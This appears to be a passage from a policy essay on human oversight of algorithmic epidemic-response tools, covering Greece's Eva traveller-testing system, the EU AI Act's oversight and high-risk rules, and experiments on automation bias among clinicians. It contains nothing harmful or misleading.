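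The designers also chose a less sophisticated method so that epidemiologists could check the estimates. They tried gradient boosting, a widely used machine-learning method, on 67,154 test results and then added one invented positive case from a single country. The estimate for one unrelated country fell by 81%, and another's rose by 504%. An epidemiologist could not have explained such changes to a foreign ministry. With Eva's simpler method, an extra positive case should not lower any country's estimate, although the designers proved this only for a very large number of traveller types.

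Some of the designers' colleagues at first thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries with few known infections. The designers responded with charts showing how uncertain the low infection estimates for those countries were. Officials saw such charts every day and used the estimates for sensitive decisions, such as which countries' travellers had to meet stricter entry rules.

Medical history, occupation and risky habits would have helped Eva predict infection, but the designers, lawyers and privacy scholars judged detailed questions too invasive. The entry form asked for age group, sex, home region, destination and contact details, and Eva received only pseudonymised or aggregated parts of the data. Bastani and colleagues point out that people can still be identified after their names are removed. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese island of Gozo on a given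 day, anyone with the passenger list could look up her result. Eva never used age or sex to define a separate traveller type that summer, so in hindsight it could have targeted tests without them.

Nobody could have reviewed Eva's individual choices, because the program started at midnight and had five minutes to process the forms and send travellers their codes, on days when 30,000 to 100,000 households had registered. People controlled it through the budgets, the entry form and the daily charts. This was probably the right level of oversight for deciding whether to swab a traveller, but a government would expect to approve each recommendation for a lockdown.

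### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
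- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles address much of what the Belgian statement leaves open about information and power, but they don't require anyone to approve the system's trade-off weights.

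A system that recommends epidemic restrictions for a whole population would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, policing and border control. The list has no entry for lockdowns or school closures, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat it as exhaustive. The Act also covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but EU guidance on medical software excludes epidemiological models that don't serve individual patients.

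The closest entry covers systems that assess a health risk posed by a person entering a member state. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of official examples, distinguishes between assessing individuals and assessing groups. A system that flags a traveller for medical checks because of body readings and recent journeys is high-risk. A system that finds an elevated risk on a flight is not high-risk if it leads to tests for everyone on board, but it is if it selects particular passengers by their individual features.

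Eva would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act today because it used estimates for groups to choose which individual travellers to test. The AI Act Service Desk also applies the high-risk label to a system that uses group statistics to flag named travellers for irregular migration. That would weaken any argument by Eva's designers that a traveller's country is not an individual feature.

It is odd that a system that decides who gets tested would face stricter duties than one that recommends closing every school in the country. One defence is that the Act is mainly concerned with people whom an authority scores individually, often without their knowledge, whereas a lockdown is public and voters, parliaments and courts can challenge it. That defence is weaker if ministers simply accept the system's recommendation and outsiders cannot see the weights behind it.

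According to the European Commission, human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it generally does not affect whether the system is high-risk. A government therefore could not avoid that classification just by having a minister make the final decision. A developer can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, but adding a human check is not enough by itself.

The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas. It could perhaps treat school closures as a matter of access to essential public services. A general power to restrict contacts would be harder to fit into these areas and might require new legislation.

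Even for listed uses, the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

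The World Health Organization's guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), is broader, covering public health and outbreak response as well as the treatment of patients, but it has no legal force. Its first principle is that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians evaluate a system during development and at set points once it is in use. It recommends publishing enough information before a system is designed or deployed to allow public debate. In the Belgian case, this would have given teachers and parents a chance to object before the program merged school contacts with all the others.

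### Whether overseers catch bad recommendations

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system, but experiments in medicine suggest that they often don't when they should. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

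| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group went wrong on more than half the scans with a bad suggestion.

Explanations may not help much either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. A normal AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3. One of the biased models tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. When the biased models came with images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced them, accuracy was still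 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

Training doesn't remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Half received ordinary chatbot advice on six cases, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. All the doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, but the first group scored 85% and the second 73%.

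None of these experiments involved epidemic restrictions. A committee considering a lockdown has days instead of minutes to decide, can ask for more simulations, and has members who may disagree with one another. But it never finds out what would have happened under the plan it rejected, whereas a radiologist can learn from a biopsy whether a rating was right. Mistakes would also be too rare to learn from. The program in the replay of England's epidemic made only 30 decisions in 300 days, so if a tenth were bad, its overseer would see only three mistakes.

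*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a better idea of when oversight helps. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. An epidemiologist is unlikely to beat a simulator at adding up admissions over 17 weeks, but may know facts missing from the simulator, such as that a laboratory is a week behind with its results or that people in one city have stopped following the rules.

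An overseer can also do harm by rejecting good advice. Suppose that ten of 100 recommendations are bad, and the overseer rejects half of them but also a tenth of the sound ones. The overseer then stops five bad recommendations and nine sound ones. This oversight is worthwhile only if following a bad recommendation does more than 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. How suspicious an overseer should be is therefore partly a value judgement, for the same reason Rudner gave about accepting hypotheses.

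A health ministry could measure these rates before relying on its overseers. It could give several groups of experts a set of simulated plans, some with a planted fault, such as a new wave that starts just after the last day the plan covers. It would then count how many faults each group found and how many sound plans it rejected. This would cost little compared with a week of unnecessary restrictions.

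### Checking facts and approving a trade-off

Such a test would cover only one of the two jobs that "expert oversight" usually combines. Suppose a program recommends closing secondary schools for three weeks and predicts that this will prevent 2,000 hospital admissions. One job is to check whether 2,000 is realistic, and the other is to decide whether preventing that many admissions justifies three weeks without school. An expert who rejects the plan without giving a reason may think the real figure is 500, or may accept 2,000 and think it doesn't justify the closure, and the minister would need to know which.

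The best argument for giving both jobs to the same people is that some faults involve both. When the Belgian program let infections rise in late August, its totals for the summer were correct, so someone who only checked figures might have approved them. A reviewer needed to understand the epidemic to see the new wave, and to make a judgement about September's patients to see that it mattered. Harvard and Winsberg's point that a model has to suit its purpose supports this argument. Using one group is also faster. If infections double every week, they rise by almost half in the four days a second committee might take.

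But ministers have a better claim than epidemiologists to decide how much a lost week of school matters, and experts who both check the facts and judge the trade-off can easily present a preference as a technical doubt. An expert who dislikes school closures may examine the forecast behind them more severely than the one behind closing bars, perhaps without noticing. A ministry can also compare factual checks with what later happens, at least for plans that go ahead, but no later data will show that the trade-off was right. If experts give a single verdict on both questions, the ministry cannot tell how good their checking was.

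The same experts could still take part in both discussions if they recorded their answers separately. They might report a 30% chance that the closure would prevent at least 2,000 admissions, and add that most of them would oppose the closure even if it did. A minister could then rely on the first statement and treat the second as the opinion of well-informed citizens. Recording the answers separately takes little extra time, and it lets the people who understand the model help discuss what it leaves out.

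A readable system, such as the threshold rule from the English replay, makes the factual check easier, but it doesn't explain why a lockdown should start at 2,000 patients instead of 3,000.

Moving the approval to ministers or citizens would not protect it from the program's influence. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans advice from the chatbot for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then asked them whether the sacrifice was right. The advice shifted their answers, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. A minister who first sees a plan labelled "optimal" may be just as easy to sway, so whoever approves the trade-off should probably see several plans before learning which one the program rates best.
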